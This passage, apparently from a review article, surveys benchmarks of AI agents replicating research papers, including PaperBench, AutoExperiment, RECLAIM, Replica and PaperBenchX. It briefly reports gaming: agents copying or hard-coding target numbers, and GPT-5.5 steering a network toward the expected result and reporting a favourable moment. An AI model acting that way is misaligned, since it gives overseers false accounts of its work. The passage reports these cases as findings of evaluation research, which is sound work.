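Claude led o1 by 7.8 points in the first scaffold but trailed it by 8.3 points in the second, IterativeAgent, so which model seemed better at replicating papers depended on the scaffold. IterativeAgent both prevented models from stopping early and changed the prompts, and the results don't separate the effects of these two changes on o1 and Claude. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's reasoning models. They think Claude might have beaten o1 if they had kept the old prompts and only prevented it from stopping early.

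Repeated runs on a single paper also varied a lot. With IterativeAgent, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three attempts at a paper on a method for estimating a simulator's parameters. On the physics-equations paper, o1 scored 21.4%, 0% and 28.9%. The averages over 20 papers are much steadier, with standard errors below one percentage point, but a score from a few papers or a single attempt could be far off. Starace and colleagues therefore recommend running several attempts.

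Splitting the scores by type of requirement shows where the agents earned their credit:

| Agent | Code development | Execution | Result match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

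Agents earned nearly all their credit for writing code. The agent with the best 12-hour score in the study, 24.4%, met almost none of the result requirements. IterativeAgent more than doubled o1's score on code but did not improve its execution score. Starace and colleagues conclude that the models could write a lot of code but couldn't successfully integrate, test and run it.

The running times fit that reading. The evaluators allowed each `reproduce.sh` up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average. Training the networks for the bird paper would take hours, so a script that finished in five minutes would almost certainly have crashed, skipped the training or run a tiny version of it. The average doesn't show which was most common.

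### How people did on the same task

To find out what a good score looks like, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. The group made three separate attempts at each of four papers, with participants taking the papers they felt most confident about replicating. They worked part-time over four weeks with the same instructions and similar hardware. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued.

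One of the four attempts ended at 24 hours, so the main comparison uses the other three papers. On those, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work per paper, while o1 scored 26.6%. The people scored 72.4% on code requirements, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on matching results. Because skilled people also reproduced few of the reported results, the agents' near-zero scores on matching results are weaker evidence against the agents than they seem.

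In a longer run of 36 hours, o1 led at first, but the people moved ahead after 24 hours. o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour, while the people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper. Tripling the time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised o1's average over all 20 papers by only 1.6 points, from 24.4% to 26.0%. o1 wrote most of what it could at the start and didn't use the remaining hours to find and fix its mistakes, so a lack of time was not what limited it.

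The comparison favours the people in some ways. Their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average, and they chose papers that suited them. They could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline measures people working with the AI tools of the time. Their 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended, which is fair because an agent's hours also include training time. With only three papers, the 15-point gap is a rough estimate. The difference in how the scores grew is more informative because it appeared within the same attempts over many hours.

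### Scores since the first paper

Full runs are expensive. Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt by o1 cost $400 in model use, or $8,000 for one attempt at each of the 20 papers, before grading and hardware. Many researchers therefore run smaller versions. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a selection of papers from PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code, and stopped its agents after one hour, partly because the first agents tested on PaperBench had gained little after that point. The limit made sense for those earlier agents, but it would hide any later progress in using longer runs.

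OpenAI has used PaperBench to help judge whether its models could do the work of an AI research engineer. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe runs on 10 of the 20 papers, chosen because each needs less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. The agent gets one attempt per paper and can't browse the web. These descriptions don't specify the scaffold or a time limit, and they rank the models in words.

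OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was its highest scorer. By the time of the GPT-5.2 card in December 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the top score, one percentage point ahead of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2-Codex then beat both, but OpenAI ran it at a higher reasoning setting than the one in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, which may explain some of its lead. OpenAI still concluded from all its tests of AI research skills that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of a capable mid-career research engineer. These rankings show that OpenAI's newer models did better on the same 10 papers. They can't be compared directly with the 21.0% from 2025, because the earlier agents could browse and were tested on all 20 papers.

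The newest scores are from October 2026. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. They assembled 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including three PaperBench papers, and asked each agent to work on every paper for three different lengths of time, between 5 minutes and 3.3 hours. These were requests that the agents could ignore, with a hidden cutoff at twice the longest request. Each agent ran at its highest reasoning setting:

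| Model | Scaffold | Papers | Runs with a score | Average replication score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 3 | 4 of 9 | 40.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 3 | 7 of 9 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3 | 9 of 9 | 31.8% |

Codex and Claude Code are the coding scaffolds that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models. All three scores are well above the first results, and the agents reached them in at most a few hours, but the data are too limited to rank the models. More than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs have no score, and those runs may have been easier or harder than the others. One of the 20 scores in the table is a zero because the run left nothing to grade. If that was one of GPT-6 Astra's four scores, the other three averaged about 53%. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko warn that the PaperBench averages rest on few graded runs.

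They also replaced the judge, o3-mini, with GPT-6 Luna, a newer and cheaper model. Luna and OpenAI's o3 agreed on 97% of the leaves in the two submissions that both graded, but their overall scores differed by 5.6 points on one submission and 0.7 on the other. The rerun was limited to four hours on an H100, while the agents' instructions allowed up to seven days on an A10, a much slower chip. Some agents may therefore have written scripts that needed more time than they got.

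Six of the 19 scripts reached the four-hour limit, whereas the average script in 2025 ran for 5.5 minutes on the slower chip. Some of the six may have hung, but the change suggests that the newer agents try to run experiments at close to full size, which the first agents rarely did. This is better evidence of progress than the average scores, because it doesn't depend on the judge. The agents may also have lost some credit by reaching the limit, since a script that runs out of time can't finish its later experiments.

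Contamination could account for some of the higher scores. Starace and colleagues noted that the original code for almost all the papers is online. They thought the models of early 2025 were probably too old to have learned from it but expected the problem to grow. The papers are now more than two years old, so the models of 2026 may well have seen the code in training.

GPT-6 Astra scored 40.1% on three papers, close to the 41.4% that people scored in 2025, also on three papers. The two sets of papers may not be the same, and the judge, the chip, the time allowed and the way of combining attempts all differed. A match on the same papers under the same conditions would be a much stronger finding.

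### What a replication score can and can't show

PaperBench measures whether an agent can carry out a long project from start to finish. Each step depends on earlier ones, and an agent that gets a step wrong has to continue without a correct version, whereas SciCode's evaluators can supply the gold solutions. A test of single functions would have missed the most interesting findings about the first agents, such as that they stopped early or wrote code for experiments that never ran.

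A score of 100% on PaperBench means that a submission meets every requirement. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to score that high, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs, and it lacks the script that the benchmark requires. The human baseline is therefore a more useful reference point than 100%.

You also can't tell from the headline score which step failed. Suppose one agent writes the bird paper's new loss perfectly, including the rule for a total of zero, and does nothing else. It scores 50% under the small rubric above. A second agent gets the loss wrong but does everything else. It writes and trains the three older losses, trains its faulty version of the new one on both collections, and finds that the faulty version happens to beat the others. It also scores 50%, although the first agent's weakness is running a project and the second's is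 writing a difficult function.

Anyone with the full list of verdicts could tell these two agents apart, and the split by type of requirement already separates writing code from running it. A failed result is harder to trace to its cause, because PaperBench lists earlier steps before later ones but doesn't record which requirements a result depends on. Starace and colleagues suggest adding these links in future rubrics. They learned from the logs that their own agents stopped early and planned poorly.

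## Experiments that change how much the agent must do

Researchers can find out which part of a replication an agent can't do by keeping the papers and the grading the same and changing only how much of the work the agent must do. AutoExperiment, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues released in June 2025 and presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, comes closest to this design. Other researchers have changed what the judge grades or what the agent receives, and some of their experiments use newer models.

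### Removing functions from working programs

Kim and colleagues chose four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a project in which people try to repeat published results. Each paper had well-maintained code that followed the text closely. The team ran each program to confirm that it returned the published results, and found 85 functions across the four programs that could be removed. To make a task, they delete the contents of n of these functions.

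The agent gets the paper, the incomplete program and the command that runs the experiments. An attempt passes only if every result is within 5% of the original code's result. If the original code reached 72% accuracy, the agent's version would have to score between 68.4% and 75.6%.

With n = 1, this is a single-piece task plus an experiment. Larger values of n bring it only a little closer to whole-paper replication. The four papers average about 21 removable functions each, so an agent with five gaps to fill still has most of the program. It also doesn't have to design the code or work out how to launch it.

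The pass rates come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are history:

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

The one-function pass rates correspond to 31, 30, 27 and 23 tasks out of 85, so the top two models differ by one task. The drop from one missing function to two is much larger than any difference between the models. Three of them lost 70% to 76% of their pass rate and GPT-4o mini lost more than 90%, though some drop is inevitable when both functions have to be right. By n = 5, most of the models had pass rates close to zero.

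The scaffold mattered about as much as the second missing function. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4o in a pipeline whose steps the researchers had set in advance, and it passed 8.3% of the tasks. When it could choose its own actions, run the code and debug it, it passed 35.3%. With the same freedom but two functions missing, it passed 8.5%. A score of about 8% could therefore come from a task with more functions missing or from a more restrictive scaffold.

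Agents did worse than single prompts in LMR-Bench, but their functions only had to pass a few unit tests. In AutoExperiment, the whole experiment has to run and return the right numbers, so being able to read an error message and try again helps more.

Agents also succeeded much more often when they had five attempts at a task and needed only one to pass, so some of their failures were on tasks they could sometimes solve. To benefit from repeated attempts, an agent would need a way to tell which one was right, and Kim and colleagues suggest work on checkers that could do this.

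### What the surrounding code gives away

When one function was missing, GPT-4o passed 34.1% of the tasks (29) without seeing the paper and 35.3% (30) with it. For this model at least, these tasks barely tested the ability to turn a paper into code.

The most likely reason is that the rest of the program revealed what the missing code should do. Suppose the bird paper's loss function is missing. The training program still calls it with a list of p values, a list of n values and a margin, and uses the single number it returns. A logging function might print each violation's share of the total. The three older losses are probably in the same file, and each may begin by calculating max(0, p − n + m). A model that has seen many similar programs could work out the new loss from these clues.

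Two other explanations fit. GPT-4o may have seen the original programs in training, in which case the surrounding code would have helped it recall the missing part. Some of the functions may be so routine that any competent programmer would write them the same way. AutoExperiment doesn't separate these explanations, but under all of them the model can pass without reading the paper.

Without the paper, GPT-4o failed every task once four functions were missing. This is what one would expect if it had been relying on clues in the remaining code, because each extra gap removes code that would help fill the others. For example, if the loss function and the progress function are both blank, the model can't use either to work out the other. The result is weaker evidence that the paper becomes useful with four gaps, since GPT-4o's pass rate with the paper was already down to 8.5% at two gaps and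 had little room to fall.

SciReplicate-Bench had a similar result, in that its models improved with code tools but not with paper search alone. Both results affect how to interpret all gap-filling benchmarks, including ResearchCodeBench and LMR-Bench. A pass shows that the model wrote a function that works in that program. It is good evidence that the model understood the paper only if the same model fails when the paper is missing, so these benchmarks need a control run without the paper. This concern applies less to SciCode, because its prompts contain only the earlier steps of a problem and no code that uses the function the model must write.

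*SpecAgent* (2025), a study of code completion, deals with the same leak by having an agent remove the target function along with every piece of code that calls it and would reveal what it does, while keeping the rest of the program valid. A benchmark of research code could do the same, but the code that calls the bird loss is the training program, and the experiment can't run without it. If the agent being tested has to rewrite the training program, the task is no longer to implement a single piece. If the evaluators put the training program back after the agent has finished, the agent can't debug its function against the real experiment. GPT-4o's 8.3% in the fixed pipeline suggests that this would lower scores a lot.

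Giving an agent some of the code in this kind of task reduces how much it must write and also provides hints about what to write, so the effects of scope and hints are hard to separate.

### Whether the number of gaps explains the fall

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble writing code over long tasks, finding the relevant context and running experiments on their own. That may well be right, but the one-function and two-function tasks differ in more than the number of gaps.

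Every attempt was limited to $1 in model costs, 50 steps and 30 minutes, whatever the value of n. An agent could spend all 50 steps on a single gap, but with five gaps it had only ten steps for each, including those for reading files and running experiments. Some of the fall may have happened because agents ran out of money, steps or time. An evaluator could test this by raising the limits in proportion to n.

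Other benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether larger limits would help. Salunkhe and colleagues cite NatureBench, which gives every task four hours and attributes 24.4% of its failed runs to insufficient budget or time. In their own benchmark, RECLAIM, they set each budget to fit the experiment, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of it. On PaperBench, tripling the time limit raised o1's score by only 1.6 points. However, agents in RECLAIM and PaperBench had hours of computing time, so these results don't show that 30 minutes was enough for AutoExperiment.

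When more functions are missing, the agent also has more results to match. If only the bird paper's new loss is missing, the agent's code affects two numbers in the main table, one for each photo collection. If the function that picks triples is missing too, the code affects the results for all four losses, so eight numbers must fall within 5%. Suppose random variation gives each number from perfect code a 95% chance of falling within that limit. The code would then pass 90% of the time with two numbers (0.95²) and 66% of the time with eight (0.95⁸). The real effect depends on how noisy AutoExperiment's experiments are, but it can only lower scores as n rises.

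Finally, the 85 functions came from only four papers, so they are not 85 independent tests. A confusing program would make all of its functions harder, and the two-function tasks reuse the same functions. All four papers also had clean code that matched the text, and messier papers might produce a steeper fall.

The fall still appears real. All four models' pass rates dropped by more than two-thirds when the limits per function had only halved, and it would take a lot of noise in the extra results to explain drops that large in every model. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of agents losing track of a longer task, of fewer clues in the code, and of fixed limits and stricter matching.

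No rerun of AutoExperiment with the models of 2026 seems to have been published. At n = 0 the task would be to run the paper's code unchanged, which is close to CORE-Bench, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively saturated that benchmark. Agents have clearly improved at running complete code, but it is unknown how many functions one would now have to remove before they start to fail.

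### Grading only the code

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the agent still writes code for the whole paper, but the evaluators don't rerun it and the judge grades only the code development requirements. The agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading a submission costs about $10 instead of $66. With the IterativeAgent scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full task. The 19-point difference comes almost entirely from leaving out requirements that o1 nearly always failed. Its code did not measurably improve when it no longer had to run experiments, since it had already scored 43.3% on the code requirements within the full task.

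Starace and colleagues call the link between Code-Dev scores and full scores weak. For o1, the correlation across papers was 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the full score. Their fitted line is full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points. *ReproAgent* (2026) reported 73.7% on Code-Dev with Claude Sonnet 4.5, *EvoMaster* (2026) reported 74.4% (against 49.1% for OpenAI's Codex), and *DeepRepro* (2026) reported 75.1%. The line predicts full scores of 38% or 39% for these three agents, but it is based on one model from 2024 that rarely ran its experiments, so it may not hold for newer agents. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. *ReproAgent* claims a gain of 53.9 points over an earlier Claude agent's 19.8%, but this comparison probably mixes the two versions of the benchmark, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% on the full task and 35.4%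 on code requirements alone.

### Giving the agent a better starting point

Most of the controlled experiments with 2026 models change what the agent receives, and leave no gaps in the code. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had four models reproduce results from 36 ICML 2026 Spotlight papers. In one condition, the agent got the code as released. In the other, it got a package prepared by earlier agents running Claude Opus 5, which had repaired the code, found compatible software versions, written scripts to launch each experiment, and written a guide explaining each choice the paper leaves open. The tasks, pass mark and 24-hour limit per paper were the same in both conditions.

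The pass mark takes random variation into account. Wang and colleagues write an agent's measurement as

Y = μ + D + ε,

where μ is the average result of running the intended experiment faithfully, D is the shift that comes from running something slightly different, and ε is random variation between runs. In the bird paper, choosing the wrong treatment of the weights could produce a D. Repeating the experiment many times would average out ε, but D would remain.

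To estimate μ and the spread of ε, five people reproduced each result on separate servers. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the scripts and measurements themselves. An agent's result must fall within about 3.04 standard deviations of the average of those five values, or within 1% of the average if that range is wider. If the five values for the bird paper were 71.0, 71.5, 72.0, 72.5 and 73.0, their standard deviation would be 0.79 and the agent would need a result between 69.6% and 74.4%. If the five values were nearly identical, with the same average, the agent would have to come within 0.72 points of it. AutoExperiment's 5% rule would allow 3.6 points in both cases, so it is lenient for stable experiments and can be harsh for noisy ones. Wang and colleagues also use a separate auditor agent to check that each number came from a real run of the intended experiment.

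The prepared package raised average success from 76.4% to 92.6%. All four models improved, by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 points to 3.9. When Wang and colleagues removed the parts of the package one at a time, every removal lowered success, and removing the repaired code or the software setup lowered it the most.

Much of the difference between these models came from their ability to repair a release and fill in its missing details. Once an earlier agent had done that work, they performed almost alike. A benchmark that starts from code that is already repaired and complete can therefore make a weaker model look nearly as good as a stronger one.

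The success rates are high partly because Wang and colleagues tested only 1,029 of their initial 1,463 results, keeping those for which the five people had got values compatible with the published one. The excluded results include some that didn't match, some that nobody could run because of missing files or faulty code, and some that needed too much computing or restricted access. The prepared packages also cut the agents' model costs by 19.7% on average, but that figure covers only the later attempts, not the cost of making the packages.

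*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a similar comparison on 15 papers. Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions, got the same tasks for each paper. One worked from the PDF and the code repository, and the other from a structured package designed for AI agents to read. A judge graded 1,743 requirements without knowing which agent had produced each output. Weighted by difficulty, the success rate was 64.4% for the agent with the package and 57.4% for the agent with the PDF and repository.

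The package did better on eight papers, worse on two and equally well on five. If the two formats were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the ten decided papers would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The pattern of gains makes it more believable, since some of the largest were on papers that train a network in several stages, where the PDF describes only in general terms how the settings of those stages affect one another.

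### Papers that came without code

In RECLAIM, a benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, how much the agent must do depends on the original paper. The benchmark has 34 Run papers, 33 Retrain papers and 33 Reimplement papers, all with the same scaffold and grading rules. The best agent at each level reproduced the chosen result for 41% of the Run papers, 27% of the Retrain papers and 15% of the Reimplement papers.

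Having to write the code made a clear difference to the agents' results, but having to train the network did not. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, succeeded on 14 papers at Run, 9 at Retrain and 4 at Reimplement. The drop from 14 to 4 is unlikely to be chance, but the drop from 14 to 9 could easily be. For three of the four agents, the average score on a 10-point scale rose from Run to Retrain, then fell at Reimplement.

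The failures also changed when the code was missing. The agents' most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 runs, 38 of them on Reimplement papers. In ten runs on Reimplement papers, the agent never launched an experiment, compared with one run on Run papers. In 58 of the 73 successful runs, the agent launched the experiment with the authors' own program.

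Unlike AutoExperiment, RECLAIM uses different papers at each level, which weakens the comparison. Papers without released code may also have less complete descriptions or address harder problems, and contamination may raise the scores on the Run and Retrain papers. Giving a second group of agents the Run papers without their code would at least keep the papers the same. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, but left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The strongest agents of 2026 may lose less when the code is missing, or they may lose as much but start from a higher score.

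Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, ran a randomised version of this experiment with people. They asked 85 teams to repeat the analysis in a study of immigration and policy preferences, randomly giving some teams the original study and its code and the others only a description of the methods and results. The first group confirmed 95.7% of the results and the second 89.3%, counting a result as confirmed if it had the same sign and fell on the same side of the cutoff for statistical significance.

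The teams without the code missed about two and a half times as many results, but they still got most of them. That loss is far smaller than the fall from 41% to 15% in RECLAIM, but the work was very different. A social science analysis usually involves much less code than a machine learning experiment, and matching a sign is easier than matching an accuracy within a narrow margin. The teams without the code also lacked the original study, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the code.

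## Replication tasks cut to one figure, one claim or one key experiment

AutoExperiment makes a replication smaller by leaving most of the original program in place. Several designs from 2026 instead have the agent reproduce a single result, working from the paper to a finished measurement. Each task in the Replica benchmark (Falck and colleagues) is one results figure. RECLAIM (Salunkhe and colleagues) uses one result per paper to represent its main claim. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses key experiments from fields such as antenna design and chemistry. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) keeps the whole paper but has the agent split it into separate claims, each with its own evidence.

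| | Replica | RECLAIM | PaperBenchX | Hans and Bilionis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 310 tasks from 100 papers | 100 papers | 93 papers | 4 papers, three runs each |
| Who picks the result | A program finds the figures and people check them | A language model proposes it and people review it | An expert in the field | The agent |
| What the agent gets | The paper with the figure blanked out | The paper, anything the authors released and the target value | The paper, a task specification and the field's own software | The paper's source files and data, but no author code |
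| Time and computing | One hour on a seventh of an H200 chip | 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 chip | 4 to 72 hours, median 7 | Runs took 1.2 to 13 hours |
| Grading | A coding agent scores five qualities | An LLM auditor traces each number to its source | A clean rerun, then a hidden rubric | The agent's own rules, plus automatic checks on its records |

### Choosing a result small enough to run

Papers usually feature their largest model or their full set of tests, but a smaller experiment often supports the same claim. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues look for the reported configuration that needs the least compute but still establishes a paper's main empirical claim. They set this target before any agent starts.

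One of their papers, SharpZO, presents a way to adapt a model that links images with text using fewer computing resources. The target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, with 16 training examples per class and one particular version of the image model. An agent succeeds if it runs an experiment itself and gets that accuracy, within a tolerance.

This saves a lot of computing, but it can also remove the baselines. In the imaginary bird paper, the target that needs the least computing might be the new loss's accuracy on the smaller photo collection. An agent could reach that number without training models on the three older losses, so it would not test the paper's claim that the new loss beats them. Some of RECLAIM's targets have several parts and may keep such comparisons.

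Even with these reduced targets, the four agents succeeded in only 73 of 400 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of the 100 results, Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced 23, Qwen3.6-27B 13 and MiniMax-M2.7 10. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody has reproduced these papers by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of those misses came from mistakes and how many from random variation.

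Agents did better on experiments that needed less computing time. On RECLAIM's 10-point scale, they averaged 4.80 on papers with an 8-hour computing budget, 3.55 on those with 32 hours and 2.54 on those with 96 hours. Only one of the 48 attempts in the 96-hour group succeeded, and agents in that group used just 6.2% of their computing time. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers with larger budgets are also more complex, because they more often require a full training run, while a paper with a small budget may only require testing a released model. If so, choosing the experiment that needs the least computing also makes the task easier.

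In Replica, the agent has to scale down the experiment itself. Its hour on a seventh of a chip is often too little for the original, so it is instructed to run the most faithful smaller version. For the bird paper, the agent might train on 20 species instead of 200 and stop early, but it would have to judge whether the four losses would still rank in the same order. This is easy to get wrong. Falck and colleagues showed some of their own agent's replications to the original authors, and one replied that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

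For PaperBenchX, an expert cuts the experiment down in advance, then writes a private solution and runs it to confirm that the work fits within the time and hardware limits. Two other experts review the task. This took about ten hours of expert work per task, but a failure is unlikely to be caused by a problem in the paper, which RECLAIM can't rule out.

### Settling what the paper leaves out

The 2026 designs leave the agent to decide many details that a paper omits, such as how to treat the weights in the bird paper, but they differ in how much help they give the agent.

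RECLAIM's agents are given the number they must reach but not the configuration that produced it. For SharpZO, the agent has to work out from the paper which version of the image model and how many training examples produced 79.42%. Agents ran the wrong experiment in 46 of the 400 attempts, and 24 of those were on papers without released code. Released code doesn't always make the configuration clear. For seven papers, a released file lists a setting that differs from the one in the paper, so the agent has to decide which to trust.

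Knowing the target number also makes it easier to fill in some details that a paper leaves out. If the bird paper reports 72% accuracy, an agent can train one network with fixed weights and one with changing weights and see which gets closer. A Replica agent can't do this unless the paper's text gives the numbers from the missing figure, so it has to infer which the authors probably used. That is arguably a better test of understanding, but failures are harder to interpret because both choices fit the printed formula.

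Agents that can see the target number can also be tempted to report it without doing the work. RECLAIM's auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, traces every reported number to the command that produced it and can recompute results from the saved outputs. It scored 53 attempts zero for serious rule violations, including copying a number from the paper or hard-coding it. Its verdicts on whether an attempt succeeded had an F1 score of 0.82 against human graders, about the same as PaperBench's judge had on individual requirements.

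PaperBenchX specifies more of the work in advance. In one public task, the agent simulates light hitting a slotted stack of thin layers that reflects some wavelengths much more strongly than others. The specification lists the four slot widths to test, an uncut stack for comparison, and the records the agent must keep. The agent still has to build the simulation, extract the resonances from the raw output, and show that the results are stable when it refines the calculation. If it can't identify a feature, it must report that instead of filling the gap with a value from the paper.

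Hans and Bilionis treat each detail missing from a paper as a hypothesis to test. Their agent writes down the question, the assumption it made, the experiment it used to test the assumption and the evidence for its final choice. One of the four papers in their study gives the equations for an example but not the amount of noise in the data, the parameter values the authors sampled or the settings for calculating rates of change. The agent had to supply all of these. The written record lets a reader see where the agent guessed, which is hard to do from finished code alone, though it doesn't make the guesses right.

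### Planning a replication and writing its code

Falck and colleagues used Replica both to compare agents and to train one, called Faraday. Faraday started as the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. It can edit files and run commands itself, or hand coding work to GPT-5.5, a far larger model running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

Replica has 242 training tasks from machine learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to science. During training, Faraday attempted each task eight times and a judge scored the attempts. The training algorithm then made the choices in the better attempts more likely. The judge also estimated how much each step contributed to the score, so the algorithm could credit steps differently.

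The grading has two stages. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure. GPT-5.5 then acts as the judge, with ten minutes to examine the agent's files, the log of its work and the original figure. It can also rerun the code. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of five qualities, and their average is the score for the attempt:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
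- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment does what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each working alone in its maker's own scaffold. Faraday scored higher than both on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. If the three were equally good, each would score highest on about a third of the tasks. The 73% is weaker evidence because Faraday had trained on those tasks. On the science tasks, its average score was only 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

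Before training, Qwen3.6-27B, the model Faraday started from, did worse than every other agent, including GPT-5.5 alone, even with the same scaffold and GPT-5.5 coding tool that Faraday used. After training, the combination beat GPT-5.5 alone. The coding tool did not change, so the gain must have come from the smaller model. Some of it may be better coding, since Faraday can write code itself, but most of it is probably better decisions about what to build, how far to shrink the experiment and when to reject the tool's work.

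A task from a 2002 paper shows what those decisions look like. The original figure shows networks that had learned to produce a regular on-off signal. Training failed at first both for Faraday and for GPT-5.5 working alone. Faraday's coding tool, which used the same model, then tried to set the network's numbers by hand instead of training it, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5 working alone had no such check. It steered the network towards the answer with chosen starting values and extra loss terms, then picked a favourable moment in training to report. Falck and colleagues took this example from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so it isn't typical.

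Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt didn't give it the same skill. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback from earlier attempts, but the final version did not do meaningfully better than the original. These results suggest that planning a replication is partly a separate skill from writing its code, so a model can be very good at coding and still have room to improve at planning.

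These results still call for caution, because Falck and colleagues built both the test and the agent, and they trained Faraday on scores from the same kind of judge that later compared it with its rivals. Faraday may have learned what this judge rewards as well as how to replicate papers. The test tasks came from new fields, but the judge and the five qualities it scored stayed the same. The attempt to improve GPT-5.5's prompt also used the judge's feedback and failed, which is some evidence against this worry, but rewriting a prompt is a much weaker form of learning than training.

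The judge's agreement with people was also modest. Falck and colleagues had 20 people with a PhD, or studying for one, rank attempts at the same task. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.19 between the judge and the experts, and 0.30 between two experts. Leaving ties aside, the judge and an expert agreed on the better of two attempts about 60% of the time, and two experts agreed about 65% of the time. These were hard cases, because Falck and colleagues had picked tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one.

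They also showed experts 41 of Faraday's attempts that the judge had rated far ahead of its rivals'. The experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them. That supports the judge's verdict where Faraday's lead was large, but Falck and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

A one-hour task on part of a chip also tests planning only narrowly, because the agent never has to manage a long project. When Falck and colleagues gave Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 enough hardware and time for eight larger experiments, Faraday did better on five. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would do at least that well by chance more than a third of the time. A test by another group, with a different judge and longer tasks, would be much stronger evidence.

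### Experiments that run but give the wrong answer

Most machine learning experiments use similar software, but an antenna designer might use Ansys HFSS, a commercial simulator of electromagnetic fields, and a materials scientist might use Quantum ESPRESSO, which calculates how electrons behave in a solid. PaperBenchX uses ten such environments across 12 research areas. Wu and colleagues argue that the software is part of the scientific problem, because a simulation can run without errors and still represent the wrong physical system.

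As in PaperBench, only the results of a clean rerun count. Automatic checks cover requirements such as units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges those that need scientific interpretation. The rubrics have 3,168 requirements, with a median of 38 per task. They cover modelling (setting up the right system), execution (running it properly) and validation (showing that the results support the paper's claim).

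Wu and colleagues report a partial score, which is the average weighted share of the rubric that an agent earned, and a full rate, which is the share of tasks on which it earned more than 90%. They tested ten combinations of model and scaffold on all 93 tasks, including these six:

| Model | Partial score | Full rate | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
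| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7.5% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's full reproduction rate amounts to 13 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1's to 12, so the order of the top two means little. Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks, and Wu and colleagues scored Claude Opus 5's attempts at those tasks instead. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten combinations achieved a full reproduction.

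Every model was weakest at validation. Across all ten combinations, 304 attempts earned at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those passed the 90% mark overall. Unlike the first PaperBench agents, these agents usually got their experiments to run, but their simulations often gave the wrong result or too little evidence for the right one.

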